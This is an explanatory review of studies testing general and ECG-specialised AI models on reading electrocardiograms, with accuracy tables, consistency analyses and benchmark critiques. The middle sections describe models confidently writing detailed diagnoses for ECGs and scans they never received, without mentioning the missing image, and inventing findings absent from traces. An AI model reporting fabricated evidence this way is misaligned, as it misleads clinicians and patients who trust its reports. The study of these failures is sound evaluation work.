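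Heart rate is about the easiest thing to measure on an ECG. A person can count the QRS complexes in a ten-second strip and multiply by six, so miscounting by one beat changes the result by 6 beats per minute. ChatGPT-5.3 had the smallest average error, 14.8 beats per minute, equivalent to miscounting by two or three beats. Grok's average error was 46.7 beats per minute, equivalent to miscounting by nearly eight beats. A ten-second strip would hold about 17 beats at the average heart rate in this test.

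The true rates ranged from 50 to 160 and averaged 105. If they were spread evenly over that range, someone who answered "105" every time would be off by about 27 on average, a smaller error than ERNIE's (31.7) or Grok's. This is only a rough comparison, because Stelling and colleagues don't list the individual rates.

Even the smaller errors matter, because other measurements depend on the heart rate. Bazett's formula, a common way to correct the QT interval for heart rate, divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. A patient with a QT interval of 400 ms and a heart rate of 75 has beats 0.8 seconds apart, so the corrected interval is 400 / √0.8, or 447 ms, just under a common limit of 450. A reader who thought the rate was 90 would get 490 ms and report a prolonged QT interval.

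### Worse than always giving the commonest answer

| Feature (number of labels) | Always the commonest label | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | ERNIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhythm (2) | 84.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| Electrical axis (3) | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 61.5% | 72.3% |
| P wave and PR interval (3) | 76.9% | 72.3% | 63.1% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 61.5% |
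| QRS width (2) | 84.6% | 90.8% | 87.7% | 66.2% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| ST segment and T wave (5) | 61.5% | 27.7% | 41.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 36.9% |
| Corrected QT interval (4) | 69.2% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| Average of the six | 75.6% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 52.3% | 58.2% | 64.9% |
| Heart rate error (beats per minute) | | 14.8 | 17.5 | 19.2 | 46.7 | 31.7 |
| Agreement between runs (mean kappa) | | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

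Every model's average is below the majority-class baseline. Only two of the 30 individual results are above the baseline for their feature, both for QRS width. ChatGPT's 90.8% on QRS width is 59 correct answers out of 65, and always answering "narrow" would have given 55.

The ST segment results are the worst, and they include many errors on normal ECGs. Eight of the 13 ECGs had a normal ST segment and T wave, so "normal" was the right answer 40 times out of 65. Claude and Grok were each right only 13 times in total, so each must have been wrong on at least 27 of those 40, either by reporting an abnormality or by calling the trace impossible to assess.

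Some of the labels are odd. For the P wave and PR interval, a model could answer "normal", "not visible" or "polymorphic P-waves" (P waves of varying shape), but not "prolonged", so the question didn't test whether a model can recognise a long PR interval. One of the four options for the corrected QT interval was a visible J wave, which is a different finding.

Thirteen ECGs are enough to show that these models made frequent mistakes on simple questions, but too few to rank the models. ERNIE came first with 253 correct answers out of 390, followed by Gemini with 252 and ChatGPT with 251. The five answers about each ECG also aren't independent observations. Stelling and colleagues estimate that an accuracy near 50% on one feature is uncertain by about 12 percentage points if all 65 answers count as independent, but by about 24 if only the 13 ECGs do. They therefore ran no significance tests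 between models.

The test also provides very little evidence about particular diseases, since only one ECG had a raised ST segment and only one had a lowered one. The reference labels are another weak point. They came from earlier clinical readings that the researchers reviewed. The researchers all have clinical experience with ECGs, but they work in nuclear medicine, plastic surgery and health management, not cardiology.

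### The same wrong answer five times

Claude had the highest agreement between runs and the lowest accuracy, while ERNIE had the lowest agreement and, by one answer, the highest accuracy.

Claude's rhythm answers were consistent but often wrong. Over five runs on each of 13 ECGs, it chose the correct one of two labels 44 times out of 65, with a kappa of 0.938 for agreement between runs. Claude therefore almost certainly gave the same answer in all five runs for 12 of the ECGs and called four regular rhythms irregular every time. A doctor who checked one of those four answers by asking again would have received the same mistake and probably trusted it more. Taking the majority answer from five runs wouldn't have corrected any of the four either.

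By contrast, ERNIE's near-zero kappa suggests that its answers barely depended on the ECG, because its answers to the same ECG agreed hardly more often than its answers to different ECGs would have. It could still score well because most of the ECGs were normal. A program that never received the ECG and answered at random, choosing "normal axis" 93% of the time and left or right equally often otherwise, would be right about 72% of the time on these 13 ECGs, with a kappa near zero. ERNIE was right 72.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04.

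A majority vote would raise that imaginary program's accuracy to the 76.9% baseline by making it answer "normal" almost every time, even though it never reads an ECG. So a gain from repeated runs is evidence of better reading only if the result also beats the baseline.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that a model with stable errors is at least predictable, so people could identify and correct its errors. A hospital can do this by testing the model on ECGs with known answers, but someone with a new ECG and no reference can't.

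When researchers test a model several times on the same questions, it can also look good or bad depending on how they count correct answers. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, three attempts at each multiple-choice ECG question. It was right at least once on 83.9% of the questions, but all three times on only 53.2%.

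### Seventy patients on a heart rhythm ward

A larger study, which used cardiologists' readings as the reference, also found that the models did no better than the baseline. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) used ECGs from 70 consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany. In July and August 2025, they put nine questions about each ECG to six general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The two doctors who set the reference agreed on 97.3% of the answers before discussing the rest.

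ChatGPT-5 did best, with 493 correct answers out of 630 (78.3%). Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 79%, or about four more correct answers. The other five chatbots scored significantly below that baseline.

A model can have high accuracy while missing every case of disease, so the researchers also calculated balanced accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the second-highest ordinary accuracy, 74.6%, but its balanced accuracy was 50.1%. ChatGPT-5's was 61.8%.

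| Finding | ECGs with it (of 70) | Found by ChatGPT-5 | Most found by any of the six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Long PR interval | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide QRS complex | 25 | 15 | 21 |
| Long corrected QT interval | 22 | 5 | 10 |
| ST shift that suggests poor blood supply | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The atrial fibrillation result is the most worrying, as four of the six chatbots missed all nine cases. A person can look for two signs of the condition, unevenly spaced beats and missing P waves, without measuring anything precisely. Nine cases is a small sample, but the failure is consistent across companies.

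The higher counts in the last column came with many false alarms. Gemini found 3 of the 14 ST shifts, but also reported 13 that weren't there. ChatGPT-4 found 21 of the 25 wide QRS complexes, but also called 41 of the 45 narrow ones wide.

A mistake about paper speed doesn't seem to explain that last result. The ward's machine prints at 50 mm per second, twice the usual speed in many countries, so a reader who assumed 25 mm per second would double every interval. A normal QRS complex of 90 ms would appear to last 180 ms, but every normal PR interval would also appear longer than 200 ms, and ChatGPT-4 reported a long PR interval on only six of the 70 ECGs. Its answers don't fit either scale, so it is doubtful that they came from measurements.

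The prompt gave the correct paper speed and included instructions to describe every lead in turn and not to rely on "pattern-matching shortcuts". ChatGPT-5 took a median of 276 seconds to start its answer, compared with 3 seconds for Copilot, and once took 14 minutes. It scored higher than the others, but this study doesn't show whether the extra time helped, because the models also differed in other ways.

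Specialised training helped with some findings. PULSE, the open model trained on ECG images, had a balanced accuracy of 64.4% with the same prompt and 69.2% with a short request for a cardiologist's impression. For atrial fibrillation, it reached 80.9% with the short prompt. Its ordinary accuracy was below 79% with both prompts.

### Textbook ECGs and children's ECGs

Chatbots can look much better on teaching cases. *How well do large language models interpret ECGs* (Kamalanathan, 2026) also used 70 ECGs, but took them from six volumes of the textbook series *Podrid's Real-World ECGs*. Two reviewers scored each answer from 1 to 7 against the textbook diagnosis. Gemini averaged 6.1, GPT-4o 6.0 and Claude 5.4.

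The scoring differs too much for a direct comparison with the Göttingen results, but an average of 6 out of 7 is hard to reconcile with finding one in nine cases of atrial fibrillation. The gap may exist because textbook authors choose clear examples, while 18 of the 70 ward ECGs had rare, multiple or borderline findings. The models may also have been trained on the books or on pages copied from them.

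Children's ECGs are a harder test because the normal heart rate and intervals change with age. In the study of 264 children by Saraç and colleagues, 54.5% had a significant abnormality, so flagging every child would have been right that often. The free versions of ChatGPT (61.0%), Gemini (60.2%) and Copilot (55.3%) available in November 2025 were right slightly more often.

The researchers preferred likelihood ratios, which don't depend directly on how many patients are ill. A positive likelihood ratio is how many times more often a test flags an ill patient than a healthy one, so a useless test has a ratio of 1. ChatGPT's was 2.05, Gemini's 1.26 and Copilot's 1.21. Copilot's confidence interval included 1, so it may flag ill patients no more often than healthy ones.

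Gemini flagged all 22 urgent rhythm disturbances. If it had flagged those ECGs at the same 70% rate as the others, the chance of catching all 22 would have been less than one in a thousand, so it was evidently responding to something in them, perhaps the very fast heart rates that most of these disturbances cause. But it also raised so many false alarms that only 11.5% of the children it flagged had an urgent problem.

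### Findings that are not in the trace

Fixed labels can't show which findings a chatbot reads from an ECG, so Lee and colleagues had an emergency doctor and a cardiologist check the explanations that GPT-4o (November 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) gave for their heart attack diagnoses. The prompt asked the models to name the abnormal leads and describe the changes in them.

| Model | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Completely inaccurate |
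| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 37 | 5 of 37 | 20 of 37 |

These shares don't estimate how often explanations are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect diagnoses. For GPT-4o, they picked ten correct alarms, ten correct all-clears, ten false alarms and ten missed heart attacks. Gemini had missed only seven heart attacks, so its sample was smaller.

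GPT-4o had 20 correct diagnoses in the sample but only two fully accurate explanations, so at least 18 correct diagnoses came with an explanation that was partly or completely wrong. The same was true of at least 8 of Gemini's 20 correct diagnoses. A doctor who used the explanation to decide whether to trust the diagnosis would often have judged it by findings that weren't in the ECG.

The format of the request may have contributed, because the models' answers had to include a field called "abnormal_leads", which could encourage them to list some. But the prompt also told them to explain why the ECG was normal if they found no abnormality, so they could have left the field empty.

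A model can also add unsupported evidence even when it doesn't have to interpret an image. Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026), in *RAG-TRACE*, had two small models write ECG reports from structured data, including the probability of each of five broad diagnoses. Before each report, a search program supplied three "cards" from a library of 47 on reading ECGs. Fourteen cards gave a limit that a measurement could confirm, such as a QRS duration of at least 120 ms. The other 33 covered things that couldn't be checked against a number in the data, such as blood potassium, heart wall thickness or paper speed.

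In reports on 1,083 patients, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B often wrote as though a criterion applied to the patient when measurement software couldn't test it or had contradicted it. GPT-4.1-mini did this at least once in 46.8% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did in 65.4%.

Most of these criteria were unsupported rather than proven false. GPT-4.1-mini used 639 criteria that had no numeric check and only eight that the measurements contradicted. Qwen3-8B used 880 without a check and 211 that the measurements contradicted, and measurements from a second program also contradicted 203 of the 211. The difference matters because a reader can refute a false QRS duration by looking at the trace, but would need a blood test to refute a statement about potassium.

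Looking up medical criteria, a common remedy for invented statements, made the problem worse here. With the same instructions and output format, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's reports with an unsupported criterion rose from 17.4% without the criteria cards to 31.1% with them. The cards were medically relevant but contained no information about the patient. In another run, the share was 46.8% with the full library and 13.8% without the 33 cards that had no numeric check.

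### Models released in 2026

The newest general-purpose models with published ECG results are those in *CardioBench*, from July 2026. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, on 13 kinds of task. The models averaged 17.25 out of 100 on ECG reading, their weakest task, and 86.38 on organising written test results into a patient's record. The difference suggests that they could handle cardiology in text far better than they could read a trace.

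The 17.25 is a combined score, not an accuracy. It combines the share of expected findings in a model's answer with a rating of the answer's overall quality. These two parts differed widely on some tasks. For example, emergency treatment plans averaged 86.80 for quality but contained only 34.75% of the expected points. For ECG reading, the two parts differed by less than two points, so the quality rating was also very low.

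The exact score calls for some caution. On the benchmark's five-option ethics questions, the models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and the researchers say someone should check the answer key for those questions. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the ECG questions, but it is a reason to check the benchmark independently.

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the news in early December 2026 found no ECG test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try.

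About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Mistakes about a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. These shares are approximate because another language model assigned the causes, though a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

The models differed most when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and measured how often a model would get all four right on all four tries. On the visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 90.2% of the four-version sets, Gemini 4 Carbon for 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62.4%. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on them by only 3.1 points, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions. *HumanSightBench*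 (2026), which has 2,876 questions about pictures, also found that current models have consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

Reading an ECG also involves counting and judging positions, but *Humanity's First Exam* has no category that covers ECGs and uses questions selected because earlier models had failed them, so its scores can't be converted into an expected error in heart rate or ST segment height. Older ECG results are also a poor guide to current models, because models can improve considerably between versions. On the 70 ward ECGs, ChatGPT-4 gave 438 correct answers and ChatGPT-5 gave 493. The autumn 2026 models may read ECGs much better than the models in these studies, but confirming that would require testing them on ECGs.

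## Diagnoses from recordings that were never supplied

A model can write a detailed ECG report without being given an ECG. *Mirage*, a March 2026 study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University, calls this the mirage effect. The model describes an image it never received, without mentioning that the image is missing or expressing any doubt. The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on many kinds of image.

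They distinguish a mirage from an ordinary hallucination. By their definition, a model hallucinates when it adds false details to a task whose premise is sound, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it cited deep QS complexes that weren't in the ECG. In a mirage, the premise is false because no recording was supplied, so no part of the model's report is based on one, even the parts that happen to be true.

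### Two hundred questions without their pictures

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that don't exist. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from medical scans to bird photographs and circuit diagrams. They sent each question to the models with no picture and no further instructions. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and a correct response would point out that there is no X-ray.

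All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When asked to identify the tissue in a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the correct textbook features. Some newer versions had higher rates than the versions they replaced.

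The rate rose to between 90 and 100% for most models when the researchers added instructions that are common in tests of multimodal models. Their prompts for other tests give an idea of these instructions. In one, they told the model to answer "based on the microscopy image" and added "You MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that obeyed couldn't object that the image was missing. Hospital software that requires a report in a fixed format could have a similar effect.

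These rates are approximate. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other response as a mirage. A response that gave only general information, without describing a picture, would also have counted. GPT-5's instructions were inconsistent, because they first covered any uncertainty but ended with a question only about a missing image, so a hedged answer could have counted as a mirage or not. Most of the categories don't involve waveforms, so the average isn't an estimate for ECGs.

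### A diagnosis for a missing ECG

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe "my ECG" and give a final diagnosis. They attached no ECG, but the prompt began with "number of image attachments: 1". They ran this prompt 200 times, changing only the random seed, which controls the model's random choices as it generates text. A program then extracted the diagnosis from each response. They repeated the procedure for a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a pathology slide and a skin mole.

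A classic heart attack (STEMI) was among the most common diagnoses. "Normal" and "no diagnosis found" also ranked high across the five kinds of image, but specific diseases together clearly outnumbered them. The exact shares appear only in a chart. The "no diagnosis found" group combines responses that noticed the missing image, refusals on safety grounds and empty responses, so its size isn't a measure of how often Gemini noticed that it had no ECG.

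Asadi and colleagues included the false statement about an attachment to imitate the information that some software adds when a user attaches a picture, so the experiment represents a picture that gets lost after the software has counted it. A person who forgets to attach an ECG sends no such statement, and Gemini's answers might mention the missing ECG more often then. The 200 runs also used one model and one wording, so they measure how much that model's answers to the same prompt vary.

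Models may diagnose so many heart attacks when no ECG was supplied partly because textbooks and websites discuss abnormal ECGs far more than normal ones, and people who ask about their own ECG are often worried about it. The same tendency could add to the false alarms on ECGs that a model does receive, such as Gemini 3 Pro's in the 36-ECG test. Asadi and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the two sets look alike, the model isn't basing its answers on the image.

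Later models have also reported signs of a heart attack that weren't there. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data, described a patient with a normal ECG whose symptoms a doctor would have treated as acid reflux. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all given the ECG, and all reported ST elevation on every run. Opus 4.7 diagnosed an acute heart attack each time and recommended an emergency transfer. Because the models had the ECG, this is a hallucination rather than a mirage. It is also a single case that the company chose to publish. Running it again without the ECG would show whether the image influenced the diagnosis.

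### When an upload fails

An image can go missing without anyone making an obvious mistake, for example if the file is corrupt or one program drops it while passing a request to another. The model then receives only the text and writes a report that looks like any other. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, it is hard to verify that an image arrived when software sends it to the model automatically. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi says that if a few files in a large batch are missing or corrupt, the model may not tell the user.

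If an ECG fails to upload and the model writes a report anyway, a doctor can still check the report against the ECG, because the hospital has the recording. But the doctor has no particular reason to do so, since the two are together in the patient's file and nothing indicates that the model never received the recording. If the report goes to another program instead of a doctor, the invented findings can enter later summaries and recommendations.

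A false "normal" may be more dangerous than the false emergencies that Asadi and colleagues emphasise. Someone will probably look at the ECG before treating a patient for a reported heart attack, but a report of a normal ECG may lead to no further checks, even though nobody has read the recording.

This kind of error is easier to prevent than a misread ST segment, since ordinary software can check that a readable file has arrived before requesting a report. Some of the same researchers also built a cardiac system in which a coordinating program compares each model's answer with the answer it gives without an image. Asadi and colleagues report that this comparison cut the system's mirage rate to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages on their own.

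### High scores without the images

The mirage effect also undermines the tests that developers use to show that models understand images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six such tests, first with the images and then without them. None of the six tests is specifically about waveforms. Three cover medical and biological images and the other three cover academic subjects and videos. The researchers define the mirage score as:

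mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models' average scores were between 70 and 80%. Average scores on individual tests ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical tests towards the upper end.

The mirage score makes no allowance for lucky guesses, so the images may have contributed more than the remaining 20 to 30% of performance that The Decoder attributes to them. Suppose a model scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% without them, by guessing at random. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, even though it learned nothing from the text of the questions. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

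Guessing explains only part of the mirage scores. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% that guessing would earn from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%, so GPT-5.1 kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed.

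Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model never received an X-ray. On questions held back from training, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

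The small model can't have been better than a radiologist at reading X-rays, so it must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions. The radiologists had no such practice. The result is strong evidence that the test doesn't reliably measure X-ray reading. ECG question sets could have the same flaw, especially if a language model wrote the questions from existing reports. But the result doesn't show that the multimodal models weren't using the images, because the winning model wasn't one of them.

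Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three of the tests without images. Its accuracy on all three was lower when they told it the images were missing and asked for a best guess than when they didn't. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did worse when told in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers think a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it assumes an image is present, but not when it is told to guess. The added sentence also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reason, so part of the drop could come from the change in the task. Developers often tell a model to guess to find test questions that can be answered without the image. Whatever caused the drop, this method will miss some of them.

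### Removing the questions that models can answer from text

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the test's training questions and the removed questions, and remove whatever it can answer as well.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

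The researchers skipped the optional third step and applied the other steps to three tests and three models. B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions. The accuracies without images and the mirage scores in this table are calculated from the counts the researchers published.

| Test (questions before and after) | Model | Right without images | Right with images | Mirage score | Right with images after B-Clean |
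| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (1,042; 240) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000; 514) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730; 428) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
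| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

These figures don't fully support the study's main claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. On MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them. The B-Clean counts may come from different runs, but the claim about every model and test looks too strong.

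B-Clean also removes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so the method would discard about half of a good test. The questions it keeps are unusual too, because all three models got them wrong without the image. Some will have misleading wording, and others may have a wrong answer in the key. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA was below the 20% expected from guessing.

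Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, or comparing them with scores from models that didn't take part in the cleaning. They place some weight on the rankings, although these changed on two of the three tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on those two, by margins of about ten questions on one and five on the other. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three tests before and after the cleaning.

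### Does a model ignore an ECG that it has?

A model that invents an answer when it has no image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that models are "very good at interpreting images". In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a broader conclusion than the study supports. He treats the study as evidence that current models don't understand what they see, and expects many jobs that require visual understanding to be safe until developers find entirely new techniques.

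Their own results show that models do use some images. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the models answered 67 to 73% of the questions correctly with the images, although none had answered any of them correctly without the images. On the cleaned MicroVQA, they did barely better than guessing. How much a model gets from an image evidently depends on the kind of image, so neither result can replace a test on ECGs.

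The 36-ECG test provides some direct evidence on whether chatbots use the pictures they are given. Akar and colleagues gave the chatbots the same text about every patient, so only the pictures could distinguish them. ChatGPT 5.2 flagged a far larger share of the patients with an occlusion than of those without. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so ChatGPT almost certainly used the pictures, even if it recognised some of them from its training data. Gemini 3 Pro's results were compatible with guessing, so they provide no evidence that it used the pictures.

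When the text differs between patients, as it does in a hospital, it is harder to tell whether a model relied on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used an image it was given. Replacing the image with one from another patient gives a further check.

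In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) made both comparisons with real emergency department ECGs. They gave four open models the text of each patient's record from the first 90 minutes, with the patient's own ECG, an ECG from a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. The models had to predict whether the patient would go to intensive care and whether the patient would deteriorate within 24 hours.

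The patient's own ECG gave no consistent benefit. For intensive care, all four models did slightly worse with it than with the wrong ECG. Google's MedGemma 1.5 did better with the patient's own ECG than with none, but the wrong ECG helped it at least as much. For deterioration, two Qwen models did better with the patient's own ECG than with the wrong one or none. All four models were fairly small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and at least one could barely do the task. The smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy for intensive care was between 52 and 54% in all three conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Because it could hardly predict the outcome from any input, its results are weak evidence about whether it neglects the ECG in particular.

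Liang and colleagues then trained that model with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small number of added weights, and separately with their own method. Their method trains four extra vectors that can influence the answer only through the image. It also rewards the model for giving the correct outcome a higher probability with the patient's own ECG than with the wrong ECG.

| Training | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
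| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

With the new method, the ECG made a large difference to the predictions, so a model's neglect of the recording can be reduced. But part of the difference in results between the right and wrong ECGs arises because the wrong one came from a patient with the opposite outcome, which would mislead any model that relied on it. The LoRA model was more accurate with no ECG than the new model was with the right one. Relying on the text may even be reasonable for this task, because the vital signs and blood tests in the record may already contain most of what an ECG could add.

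## Right diagnosis, wrong evidence: ECG models tested step by step

Models trained specifically on ECGs name the correct diagnosis far more often than general-purpose chatbots do. They also cite particular leads, waves and intervals in their explanations, which a doctor might use to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. But when researchers asked such models to find the evidence in the trace, the models usually failed, even on ECGs they had diagnosed correctly.

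### Explanations written by other language models

A model needs many written examples to learn to explain ECGs. Hospital archives hold huge numbers of ECGs with a short diagnosis, but few in which a cardiologist explained the reasoning. Developers therefore usually have an existing language model write the explanations. How much these explanations are based on the recording depends on what information that model was given.

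| Model | Writer of the explanations | What the writer had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PULSE | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Diagnoses and written reports |
| OpenTSLM | GPT-4o | A plot of the signal and the correct answer |
| GEM | A general-purpose language model | Diagnoses and measurements of individual heartbeats |
| ECG-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Measurements of individual heartbeats and a textbook procedure |

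The Llama 3 model that wrote the questions and answers for PULSE never received an ECG. If a report mentioned an old heart attack, the model could add the Q waves that textbooks describe, even if the patient's trace had none. Liu and colleagues had another Llama 3 model score the questions and answers for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and sent low-scoring ones to human experts. That filter can remove confused or badly worded text, but an invented Q wave in a clear sentence would probably pass.

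Oh and colleagues say OpenTSLM's explanations were generated from question-and-answer pairs, but *OpenTSLM* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also had a plot of each signal when it wrote them. The plot may not have helped much, because GPT-4o already had the correct answer and could justify it from general knowledge. It also read ECG images badly when Liu and colleagues tested it.

The datasets for GEM and ECG-R1 are better in this respect because they include measured values. *GEM* (2025) introduced 30,000 training examples annotated with features of individual heartbeats. For ECG-R1, a program measured 14 series of values for each of the 12 leads, including the PR interval, QRS duration and T-wave height. DeepSeek then wrote 30,000 explanations from these values, following a five-phase procedure that Jin and colleagues adapted from a textbook chapter on reading ECGs. They added the procedure because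 the model that wrote GEM's explanations had relied on its general knowledge to connect measurements with diagnoses, and made medical errors.

With such data, a sentence about a patient's QRS duration is at least based on that patient's QRS complexes. But when the trained model reads a new ECG, it doesn't receive the measurements and has to infer them from the image or signal.

### A judge that never receives the ECG

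Researchers often use an LLM judge to score explanations. This method has a similar weakness, because in many ECG datasets a language model also wrote the reference text. Oh and colleagues argue that such a score mainly measures how well one model imitates another's writing. The judge can assess whether an explanation is medically plausible, but not whether the trace shows the features it cites, such as a notched R wave.

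In the ECG-R1 study, DeepSeek wrote the training explanations, chose the key phrases that earned extra reward and scored the finished model. Jin and colleagues also used a second judge, GLM-5, from another developer. This helps to rule out favouritism, but neither judge had the ECGs to compare the outputs with.

Good evidence also supports the use of LLM judges. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of cardiologists on two tasks and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear match. GPT-4o's average scores were also within about two points of the cardiologists' on a 100-point scale. A judge can therefore stand in for a cardiologist when the reference is sound, but it can't detect an error in the reference or confirm a finding that the reference doesn't mention.

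Jin and colleagues also had four cardiologists rate outputs on 100 ECGs. The cardiologists scored PULSE slightly higher than GEM for freedom from medical errors (3.97 compared with 3.89 out of 5), while the LLM judge scored GEM far higher on "ECG feature grounding" (65.3 compared with 41.6 out of 100). The two scales measure different things. Jin and colleagues suggest that PULSE made fewer errors because its answers were short. A longer report gives the judge more findings to match with the reference, but it also leaves more room for errors.

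### One left bundle branch block, question by question

Oh and colleagues built *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* to test models' evidence without a reference explanation. Its 6,443 cases come from two public collections, PTB-XL from Germany and MIMIC-IV-ECG from a Boston hospital. They cover 17 diagnoses, including conduction blocks, thickened heart muscle and heart attacks. For each diagnosis, the researchers aimed for 100 cases with it and 100 without it from each collection, though some rare diagnoses have far fewer.

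The researchers took the correct answers from their measurement program and kept only cases where the program's diagnosis matched the collection's label. Three internal medicine specialists checked 147 cases, one for every route to a diagnosis in each collection. The researchers reviewed the rest by hand under the specialists' supervision.

Complete left bundle branch block shows how the test works. In this condition, the fast fibres that normally activate the left ventricle don't conduct, so the signal has to spread slowly through the muscle from the right side. This makes the QRS complex wide and changes its shape. The test begins with a yes-or-no question about whether the ECG suggests the diagnosis. Whatever the model answers, it then has to work through the findings that support the diagnosis. In one version of the case, there are four:

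| Finding | Evidence the model must point out |
| --- | --- |
| Long QRS duration | When the QRS complex occurs, and how long it lasts |
| Dominant S waves (downward deflections) in leads V1 and V2 | When they occur |
| Upright QRS complex without a Q wave in the leads facing the heart's left side | Which leads show it, and when |
| Notched R wave in the same group of leads | Which leads show it, and when |

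For the first finding, the questions are:

1. **Criterion selection.** Which criterion should the reader check for this diagnosis? The correct option is the QRS duration.
2. **Finding identification.** Is the QRS duration prolonged on this ECG? Here it is.
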